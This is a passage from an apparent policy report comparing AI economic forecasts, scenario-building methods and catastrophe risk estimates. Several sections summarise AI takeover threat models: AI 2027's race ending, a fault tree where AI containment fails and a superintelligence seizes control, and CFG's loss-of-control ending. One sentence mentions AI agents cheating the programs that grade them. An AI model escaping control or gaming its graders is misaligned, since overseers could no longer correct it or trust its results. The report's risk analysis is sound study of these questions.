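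MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that progress needn't speed up in every field, because enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. This is less convincing as an argument that AI would transform the wider world. Their list of what changed after 1925 includes penicillin, jet aircraft and high-yield crops, and daily life would have changed much less in a century without advances of that kind.

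They expect physical production to catch up through robots that build factories, which then build more robots. They compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. People would have to build the first good ones, so growth would start slowly, but industrial output might eventually double every few years or even months. Prices could fall as production grew, as they have for solar panels, which have become more than 200 times cheaper since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That is a price cut of roughly a quarter with each doubling of capacity.

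The total supply of energy is a distant limit on growth. Humanity uses the equivalent of about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so 100 times as much would still be only about 1 percent. Waste heat would eventually become a problem. If fusion plants produced half as much power as Earth receives from the sun, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. Long before then, growth would depend on how quickly people could get permission for power stations and build them.

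These physical limits are a much stronger argument against a century of progress in a decade than against transformation by 2100. If good robots took until 2060 and the first factories full of them took another ten years, industry would still have thirty years to grow before 2100.

### An economic model of 2026 to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three scenarios for the American economy up to the start of 2030. Jones is Charles Jones, whose equation for research appeared in the previous section. The scenarios are not forecasts, because they have no probabilities attached.

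Their model divides the economy into tasks. To a first approximation, AI raises productivity by

labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × how often people use it for them × gain from each use

In the substantial case, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The gain is on a logarithmic scale, where 0.45 means 57 percent more output for the same cost.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
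|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | About 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
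| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, which here means management, professional, sales and office jobs. GDP rises much more than productivity because automation attracts investment, leaving the country with 56 percent more capital than it would otherwise have. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher, because workers such as electricians and carers have become relatively scarce. Workers as a whole earn about the same as they would have without AI, so almost all of the gain goes to owners of capital.

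The 15 percent growth rate depends on both what AI can do and how widely people use it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all work. The extreme case requires that share to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years. If AI became as capable as in the extreme case but people used it only as often as in the modest one, the formula above would give a productivity gain of about 5 percent instead of 14 percent.

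Even the extreme case doesn't reach the tenfold acceleration of growth that some modellers use to define transformative AI. Growth of 15.4 percent is nearly eight times the normal rate, and by 2030 it would have lasted only a year. If it continued, the economy would double about every four and a half years, which would soon remove any doubt that AI was transformative. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

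In Korinek and colleagues' model, self-improvement appears only as an assumption about how quickly the gain from each use of AI grows. Research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so when GDP is 32 percent higher, so is the research budget. By 2030 this has raised the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate for research is likely a lower bound, since they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's analysis, research effort grows at least ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Probably the biggest difference between the two analyses is that MacAskill and Moorhouse treat AI as a vast new population of researchers, whereas Korinek and colleagues treat it as something that makes the whole economy richer, including its research budget.

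### AI as a tool or as a worker

Sytsma's RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) compares two economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps human researchers but never works alone. In "Agent World", AI workers are at least as productive as people, can replace them in any job, and multiply as companies buy more computing power. Much about such an economy is unknown, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions.

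| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. A few explosive simulations pull this average up. An economy growing at the median rate of 4.6 percent would be only about 1.7 times as large as one growing at 2 percent.

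Tool World gains so little partly because of how Sytsma defines it. AI tools can raise output in that scenario only by helping researchers find new ideas, so a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast with AI adds nothing to output. In the Anthropic Institute's model, a given gain raises productivity by the same amount whether AI helps a worker or replaces one, and the difference is mainly in who gets the money. AI that remains a tool could therefore add considerably more to growth than Sytsma's 0.2 percentage points.

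Agent World is too optimistic in other ways. Sytsma assumes that developers have made AI safe, that workers and firms adjust without cost, and that AI can replace people in physical jobs as well as office jobs. The model has no explicit limit on energy. The results depend most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support. There is no direct evidence for this number, so Sytsma varies it a thousandfold.

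In simulations where AI makes up more than 90 percent of all researchers, Agent World's growth advantage exceeds 15 percentage points a year by 2045, but the advantage is small where AI makes up 10 to 50 percent. These shares include researchers in every field, so a company that fully automated AI research would not produce such explosive growth while other laboratories still relied on people.

Slower growth could still add up to a transformation by the end of the century. If the median Agent World rate of 4.6 percent somehow continued until 2100, the economy would grow about 28-fold, compared with less than fourfold at 1.8 percent.

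### Productivity and employment so far

AI has had little visible effect on the overall economy. In a 2026 study by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Korinek and colleagues also describe AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted, with mixed evidence on whether it has lowered starting wages in the most exposed jobs. Only 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, according to the US Census Bureau, and many of those used it for just a few tasks.

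The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, which is closest to the modest case. The American public expects more. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 and put their answers into the model, the median result was a GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030, almost the same as in the substantial case. The executives know more about their own firms, but most of their experience is with weaker models than today's. The public's answers varied widely, with about 30 percent expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it and 49 percent expecting it to at least halve the time.

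These figures are strong evidence that AI has not transformed the economy yet, but they are little help in predicting 2030. The Anthropic Institute's three cases all start from the same data for mid-2026, and nearly all the differences between them appear after 2027, so an economy heading for 15 percent growth would look much like today's.

The contrast with Anthropic, where METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, has two possible explanations. AI may be improving mainly at narrow tasks, or it may be improving broadly while businesses take time to adopt it. Employers could help tell these apart by giving each new model, as soon as it comes out, to some staff in jobs such as nursing, management and programming. If each model helped programmers much more than the last but made hardly any difference to nurses and managers who were using it properly, slow adoption could not be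 the explanation.

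## How scenarios change when self-improvement is taken as given

Nobody yet knows whether AI's self-improvement will sustain itself, or whether the gains will spread beyond a few kinds of work. Some scenario writers assume that AI takes over AI research and work out what happens next. Others treat self-improvement as one possibility among several and include at least one scenario in which it stalls. A policy can look sensible in one kind of scenario and useless in the other.

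### How the *AI 2027* team built its story

*AI 2027* takes self-improvement as given. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They arrived at the "race" ending, in which AI takes over, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then wrote the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

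AI 2027 gives its reasons for including self-improvement in a separate forecast. But the story never shows a future without it, because its two endings diverge only after AI is already doing the research.

The tabletop exercise takes self-improvement for granted even more openly. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, it starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this moment because it is the last in the story that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". Eight to 14 people play for four hours. Governments sometimes leave the company in charge, and the AI sometimes turns out to have its own goals. Every game includes cyberattacks, and a few have ended in a world war.

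Most of the games also end with superintelligence. This is only weak evidence that superintelligence is likely, because every game starts with the hardest-to-predict part of the technology already in place. The games are more informative about what people might do once they have that technology.

### Five scenarios from stagnation to take-off

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is a good example of the second approach. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, differ in whether automated research makes AI progress fast and whether one developer or many control the most advanced AI.

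| Scenario | Pace of AI progress | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual, then stalls | Useful AI spreads widely, or criminals exploit freely available models |
| Big AI | Gradual | AI workers drive growth, or a few companies become too powerful to challenge |
| Diplomacy | Fast until a major AI incident | Licensed development, or an unstable pause |
| Arms Race | Fast | Open war, or a long stand-off |
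| Take-off | Very fast | Humans lose control, or developers around the world share the lead |

CFG began with 25 factors that could affect important policy decisions. It kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no question. The questions include whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, whether developers can reliably align AI that is too capable for humans to check, and whether the United States and China are in an escalating race.

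Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. CFG discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty outside experts commented, and CFG changed some stories in response. For example, it had assumed an arms race would lead to open conflict, but added the long stand-off after experts suggested governments might act more cautiously.

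Self-improvement was only one of the nine questions, but it had a disproportionate effect on which combinations CFG kept. CFG dropped combinations in which AI research isn't automated and alignment remains unsolved, reasoning that alignment matters less when AI is weaker. It also dropped arms races without automated research, because it thought governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains. Taken literally, these two rules remove 192 of the 256 combinations without automated research and none of the 256 with it. CFG included futures without self-improvement, but explored them much less thoroughly.

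The rule about arms races is hard to defend. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) includes a scenario, Slow Burn, in which AI progress slows after 2028. But AI is still central to military operations, countries restrict one another's access to chips, and governments launch frequent cyberattacks using AI.

The British report also has a more up-to-date account of a possible slowdown. In CFG's Plateau scenario, progress has stalled by late 2026 because developers have run out of good training data and AI agents cheat the programs that grade them. In reality, late 2026 brought the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. These developments rule out a plateau in 2026, though one could still come in 2029. Even the British report's two slow scenarios now include RSI in the wide sense, because in both, AI writes nearly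 all code by 2030 and speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

Neither organisation says how likely its scenarios are, and counting them would be a misleading way to estimate this. Three of CFG's five scenarios involve fast progress, while only one of the British five is a take-off. Giving each scenario equal weight would imply a 60 percent chance of fast progress from CFG's set and a 20 percent chance of a take-off from the British set. Those figures would mostly reflect which scenarios the writers thought policymakers needed to read.

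### Seven pathways and a fault tree

*Pathways to short TAI timelines*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, instead assumes that transformative AI arrives by 2035. AI does AI research in only some of its seven scenarios.

Five of the seven scenarios come from a decision tree. If extra computing power keeps improving AI without serious bottlenecks, it could produce transformative AI alone ("Straight Path") or together with automated AI research ("Dual Engine"). If scaling stalls, AI companies might earn enough money to overcome the bottlenecks ("Rising Tide"). Otherwise, automated research could keep progress going at its old pace ("New Spark") or accelerate it ("New Engine"). The other two scenarios rely on a new approach to building AI. Only three of the seven require automated AI research.

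Convergence Analysis argues that having so many plausible routes to transformative AI should make people more confident that it will arrive by 2035. That is reasonable for someone who had considered only self-improvement and then realised that scaling might be enough. But the number of routes alone is weak evidence. "New Spark" and "New Engine" are moderate and strong versions of the same idea, and counting them separately doesn't make that idea more likely. Several routes also depend on the same supply of chips and money, so a single shock could block them together.

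Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, break self-improvement into separate steps. They use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how something like a nuclear power station could fail. The disaster goes at the top, and the conditions that could cause it go underneath. In this case the disaster is a superintelligence seizing control and causing a global catastrophe, which requires all six of these conditions:

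- AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Someone builds a "seed AI" able to start the process.
- Attempts to limit or contain the AI fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Someone who doubts that self-improvement can reach superintelligence can put a low probability on the first condition without rejecting the rest. Barrett and Baum left the probabilities blank because many were highly uncertain. Even without numbers, the tree helps show where a policy might work. For example, a review board could stop a dangerous project from building a seed AI. People could also intervene during a slow take-off, but not during a very fast one.

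Barrett and Baum's tree covers only disasters caused by self-improving AI, so if self-improvement fails, it leads to no catastrophe. It therefore misses harms that don't require AI to improve itself. In one ending of CFG's Plateau, for example, hackers remove the safeguards from a freely available model, and ransomware attacks overwhelm shops and local governments.

### What matters once self-improvement is given

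A scenario that takes self-improvement as given rules out a plateau, and the date matters less. If a company built its superhuman coder in 2030 instead of 2027, the players in the tabletop exercise would face many of the same decisions. The date still has indirect effects. With a few more years, China might be able to make all of its own advanced chips. Barrett and Baum cite an argument that an earlier take-off would be slower, and so easier to contain, because computers would be less powerful. But people would have had less time to learn how to make the AI safe.

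A short lead over rivals becomes much more important. At one point in *AI 2027*, the leading company, OpenBrain, has an AI that makes its research 50 times as fast, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Two months at that speed equal 100 months, or about eight years, of ordinary research. At the threefold speed-up in CFG's definition, the same lead would equal six months.

This is why the number of companies close to the front matters so much in stories about self-improvement. OpenBrain isn't sure that its AI shares its goals. It may lose control of the AI if it continues, but stopping to check could let a competitor overtake it. A company two years ahead of everyone else could wait without losing its lead. The distribution of power also matters, because a few months' lead could give a company's managers, or the government that controls them, a lasting advantage over everyone else.

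### Testing a policy in a story

The main benefit of fixing an assumption is that writers can examine its consequences in detail. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. For example, the proposal to "win the race against China" is incomplete until someone explains what the winner would do with a one-year lead.

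Retraining is another example. In past waves of automation, displaced workers eventually found new kinds of work, so governments might plan to retrain office workers whose jobs AI takes. But if AI can do all office work, it may soon learn to build robots that can do manual jobs too. A writer telling this story has to say which jobs will still exist and for how long.

This kind of test changed the group's own plans. The group wanted its next scenario to include an agreement between the United States and China to pause development before either had a superhuman coder. While writing the scenario, it realised that the countries would find it hard to trust the agreement without ways to verify it, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So the group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and gave verification a higher priority in its policy work.

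AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040. Taking that early arrival as given makes the plan easier to work out and test than varying nine assumptions at once, but it's also easy to mistake the assumption for a fact. The argument against retraining, for instance, holds only if AI can do nearly everything. In the British Slow Burn scenario, AI mostly displaces junior workers, who often have to take large pay cuts when they change careers, so retraining could help them a lot.

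### Why detail makes a story convincing

Readers of a story also can't easily tell a solid prediction from a guess. Writers choose one event and continue from there because, as the AI Futures Project points out, it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Writers can mislead themselves too, because people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. The group considers relying too heavily on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of this approach, and recommends policies that would also work in other plausible futures.

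The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, compares that scenario to a psychology experiment. People read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail to a story can make it feel more likely, but cannot raise its probability.

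Marcus then estimates the probability of the darker ending. He supposes that it requires eight independent events, each with a 5 percent chance. The chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about four in 100 billion.

He is right that the probabilities multiply, but this number is far too low. The steps aren't independent, because an AI that automates coding makes automated research much more likely. The calculation should use the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If those chances averaged 80 percent, the answer would be about 17 percent. That may be too high, but it shows that the result depends almost entirely on the numbers someone puts in.

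Marcus also counts a late step as a failed one in this calculation, although he says elsewhere that a late step would delay the rest of the scenario. He thought AI agents were unlikely to truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. METR guesses that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026. If that is right, this step came less than a year late, and the later steps could still follow.

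Any detailed story about the future, whether *AI 2027* or CFG's story of a failed training run in 2027, is extremely unlikely to come true exactly as written. It is more useful to ask how likely the future is to resemble the story in the ways that matter for a particular decision.

### How much of the future a scenario covers

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show why it helps to keep the steps separate. Their tree asks whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are wrong from the start and, if they aren't, whether it later fails to correct them when they go wrong. If each answer has a 50 percent chance of being yes, the chance of catastrophe is

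(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 19 percent.

Assuming that transformative AI is certain, and that a takeover and wrong goals are less likely, gives almost the same result, about 20 percent. But half of all futures in the first case have no transformative AI, while all futures in the second case have it. Someone who heard only "about 20 percent" would not know whether to prepare for a world without transformative AI.

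The same method can show how much of the future a scenario covers if it makes all three of the assumptions in this report. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 90 percent chance that no catastrophe interrupts AI development first. If none does, there is a 60 percent chance that AI research reaches self-sustaining acceleration this century. If it does, there is a 90 percent chance that AI transforms the world before 2100. The chance that all three assumptions hold is

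0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.486.

Each assumption seems more likely than not, but the chance that all of them hold is slightly less than half. Suppose the scenario also specifies that the acceleration starts by 2030 and that only two developers are near the front. If those details have chances of one in three and one in two, given everything before them, the chance of the whole scenario falls to about 8 percent.

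For example, this affects advice to a government choosing between retraining workers and developing technology to verify an international pause. The table gives each policy an invented score out of ten in each kind of future, and assumes a 50 percent chance of a transformation even without self-sustaining acceleration.

| Future | Share of futures | Verification | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining acceleration and transformation | 48.6% | 10 | 1 |
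| Self-sustaining acceleration without transformation | 5.4% | 2 | 4 |
| Transformation without self-sustaining acceleration | 18% | 3 | 9 |
| Neither | 18% | 0 | 5 |
| A catastrophe comes first | 10% | 0 | 0 |

A scenario that takes all three assumptions as given includes only the first row, where verification beats retraining by ten to one. Across all the rows, verification averages 5.5 and retraining 3.2. Verification still comes first, but retraining is valuable enough that a government with money for both should probably fund each.

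If the chance of self-sustaining acceleration is 30 percent instead of 60, the averages become 3.4 for verification and 4.8 for retraining, so the order reverses. With these scores, the two policies are equally good when the chance is about 41 percent. A scenario that takes self-improvement as given leaves out this probability, which is the only one the choice between the policies depends on.

### RAND's advice on using forecasts

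Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of arguing about exact probabilities. The example above fits this advice, even though the best policy changes at 41 percent. The government needs to know roughly which side of 41 percent the chance is on and how bad a mistake would be, but it doesn't need to know whether the chance is 55 or 65 percent.

Some decisions can also wait for better evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing safety and security measures on what AI can do, because a dangerous ability can cause harm before many people use it. Policies for workers can respond to changes in jobs and productivity, which usually come later than the abilities themselves. In the example, the government could start work on verification now and expand retraining when AI begins to displace workers.

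Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to show how a decision would change the outcome. *AI 2040* does this in a simple way by giving one date for superintelligence if governments do nothing and another if they act. In war games held in 2024, the decisions participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

The RAND report recommends deciding in advance what evidence would make a government change its plans. Its examples include AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Using a slightly different measure, Anthropic estimates that the share of its research that Claude led rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. A government that waits for the 50 percent mark before making a plan may therefore have very little time left.

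Both examples would lead a government to expect faster progress. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI could enter another winter, but they largely assume continued progress and don't develop the winter scenario in detail. Governments also need to decide what would count as evidence of a plateau. One sign might be two generations of much larger training runs that barely improve AI's performance on new tasks, including at companies where AI already does most of the research.

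## How likely a catastrophe is to come first

A catastrophe that stops AI development for the rest of the century probably won't come before transformative AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in its 2022 tournament gave a 20 percent chance that a disaster will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9 percent. Both figures include disasters caused by AI. A smaller disaster, such as a war over Taiwan, is more likely and could delay AI by several years. That delay would matter much more to a forecast for 2030 than to one for 2100.

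### Delay, collapse and extinction

An interruption to AI development changes whether a forecast comes true only if it lasts longer than the time between when AI would otherwise have arrived and the forecast's deadline. Interruptions can delay AI development by a few years, destroy the industrial society that AI depends on, or end humanity.

Another pandemic like COVID-19 will very likely happen this century, but it is very unlikely to keep transformative AI from arriving by 2100. A health commission cited in Gavi's *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* estimates a 23 percent chance of a pandemic on that scale within ten years and a 48 percent chance within 25. Both figures imply a risk of about 2.6 percent a year, which gives about an 85 percent chance by 2100 if the risk stays constant. Such a pandemic would probably cause a short delay at most, since OpenAI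 released GPT-3 a few months into the last one and ChatGPT before it was over.

A collapse would be far more serious, because nobody could make advanced chips or run large data centres until people had rebuilt much of the economy, which might take decades.

Most forecasts count deaths, which are a poor guide to how long AI would be delayed. A short war that wrecked a few chip factories might delay AI by years while killing relatively few people, whereas a pandemic that killed 1 percent of humanity would leave the factories intact.

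### Nuclear war and pandemics

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, debated them in teams and then revised them. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Participants answered the questions about deadly pathogens in separate surveys without discussion, because the organisers worried that the written arguments might help someone build a weapon.

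The table gives the median answers, along with those from a later survey by Open Nuclear Network (2024) of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters.

| Disaster | By | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | 2045 | 1% | 5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |
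| An engineered pathogen kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 0.8% | – |
| A natural pathogen kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 1% | – |
| Pathogens of either kind cause extinction | 2100 | 0.012% | 1.01% |

These numbers are much less precise than their decimal places suggest, and superforecasters' answers are not reliable even to within a factor of two. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. In the later survey, superforecasters gave only a 1 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill 10 million by 2045. The later question covers five fewer years, but its death toll is about 80 times lower, so its probability should almost certainly be higher. The two groups may have had different members, and Russia's threats over Ukraine were fresh in 2022, which could explain some of the difference.

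History doesn't narrow the range much. The Forecasting Research Institute found that most forecasters counted no nuclear catastrophes in 77 years, because the bombs dropped on Japan killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Some then used the "rule of three", by which the yearly risk is probably below 3/*n* after *n* years without an event. For 77 years, that limit is 3/77, or about 4 percent. A risk of 4 percent a year would make a catastrophe almost certain by 2100, so the limit excludes very little.

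Forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. This disagreement probably explains why experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed only twofold for catastrophe but more than sevenfold for extinction. It matters less for AI, because a nuclear war could destroy the chip industry without a nuclear winter.

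Natural pandemics have a longer record. According to Bridget Williams's summary, the tournament's teams most often estimated that a pathogen kills at least 1 percent of humanity about once every 300 years, which implies a 20 to 24 percent chance by 2100. Most forecasters gave a lower chance because medicine has improved. Engineered pathogens have no comparable record, and the experts' estimate of a 1.01 percent chance of extinction from them is based on only seven people's forecasts.

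Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a 3.3 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2120. Rose Hadshar compares this with the superforecasters' 0.01 percent chance of extinction by 2100. Ord's estimate covers 20 more years and includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, but those differences can't easily explain a gap of more than 300-fold. Ord and the superforecasters are close on nuclear war, at 0.1 and 0.074 percent.

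People who gave high probabilities for one kind of disaster also tended to give high ones for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected their general outlook as well as their knowledge of bombs or viruses. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where people often discuss these risks, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Wording can also affect the answers. In a survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of the probability of extinction about a million-fold. An institute employee thought the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, but nobody had tested this. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, ten of 161 forecasters gave nuclear extinction a probability of exactly zero, which nobody could justify.

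Track records don't yet show who is right. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts with the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions and found no relationship between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

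The newest large assessment adds little independent evidence, because its probabilities trace back to the 2022 tournament, according to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026). In that assessment, released in October 2026, a commission set up by *The Lancet* identified two threats that could end humanity this century: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI. The commission left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because it was too early to quantify the danger (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*), though that danger still adds something to the total risk.

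### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan matters to AI because its chipmaker TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips in 2023, including those designed by Nvidia and Google. TSMC's chairman has said that its factories could not operate after an invasion, because they depend on materials, spare parts and software from Europe, Japan and the United States. Production could move to Samsung, Intel or TSMC's own factories abroad, but that would take years.

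The available odds of a war are old. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, collected several:

- In July 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14 percent chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan killing at least 100 people within five years. At a constant rate, that is about 3 percent a year, or 36 percent over 15 years.
- In May 2023, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 29 percent chance of an invasion by 2030 and 40 percent by 2035.
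- In yearly polls of international relations scholars, between 6 and 11 percent expected China to use force within a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders turned this into a 71 percent chance over 15 years.

The last figure deserves very little weight. It uses the share of scholars who answered "yes" as the probability of war, but 8 percent of a group expecting something doesn't necessarily mean the group thinks it has an 8 percent chance. The superforecasters' figure is more sensible, though it comes from six people and includes clashes that wouldn't close a factory.

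Sales of AI chips were still growing fast in mid-2026, so no invasion has cut the chip supply so far. That is only weak evidence that the risk was lower than 3 percent a year, because even at that rate the chance of five years without a war would be about 86 percent. For lack of anything newer, 2 to 3 percent a year is a reasonable guess for the risk of a war that seriously disrupts the supply.

### From a chip shortage to years of delay

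Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to convert a shortage of computing power into years. They assume that the length of tasks AI can do depends on the quality of its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power too. Time horizons and research computing power both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Given their assumptions, it follows that

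growth rate of time horizons = constant × growth rate of computing power.

If computing power grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members have nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training. They found that time horizons rose with training compute roughly as predicted, although the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this evidence decisive.

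They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can do them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress towards it comes after the slowdown begins.

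A war over Taiwan would be more abrupt. Whitfill and colleagues model slower growth and not a sudden halt to supply, but their formula gives a rough answer. If growth falls to a fraction *r* of its usual rate for *D* years and then recovers, the delay is

*D* × (1 − *r*).

Chips already in data centres outside the war zone would mostly keep working, so the total would stop growing rather than fall to zero. If replacing Taiwan's factories took five years and growth stopped in the meantime, the delay would be five years. If factories elsewhere kept growth at 40 percent of its usual rate, the delay would be three years. A 3 percent yearly risk of such a war means about a 26 percent chance in the next ten years, so the expected delay is only about a year. The actual outcome, however, would be either no delay or one long enough to upset any forecast of a short timeline.

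Companies could shorten the delay by working harder on algorithms. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected this to make up for some of the shortage. A self-sustaining speed-up in software would shorten the delay much more, but Whitfill and colleagues exclude this by assuming that computing power, not labour, limits research. A wider war could lengthen the delay by destroying power stations or killing researchers, many of whom live around San Francisco and London.

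### The forecast of less than 1 percent by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include these disasters in a forecast of transformative AGI, by which they mean AI that is deployed at scale and can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This is a much stricter standard than transformative AI. They list ten necessary conditions, estimate the chance of each if the earlier ones hold, and multiply the estimates.

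| What has to happen | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | – |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 75% |
| Good robots become cheap and common | 60% | 90% |
| Industry makes enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| All the technical steps | 1.1% | 57% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
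| AI does not cause or advise a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% | 98% |
| Everything | 0.4% | 41% |

The figure for war comes from a 40 percent chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because of Taiwan, and a 75 percent chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline. The figure for pandemics combines a 5 percent chance that a natural pandemic would derail AGI with a 5 percent chance that an engineered one would. The figure for depressions is based on the assumption that one occurs every 200 years and that half of them would delay AGI long enough to miss the deadline.

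Disasters explain little of the low result. If no war, pandemic or depression could derail AGI, the chance of it arriving by 2043 would rise only from 0.4 to about 0.7 percent. Removing regulation and AI-caused delay as well would raise it to 1.1 percent. But if all the technical steps were certain and the risks of derailment stayed the same, the chance would be 38 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the technical steps account for 82 percent of the drop from 100 percent to 0.4 percent, and the three disasters for 9 percent.

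As with Marcus's calculation for *AI 2027*, the result depends heavily on whether each estimate takes the earlier steps into account. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made some adjustments for this, such as raising their estimate of the risk of war because Russia or China might attack if an American company were about to build AGI.

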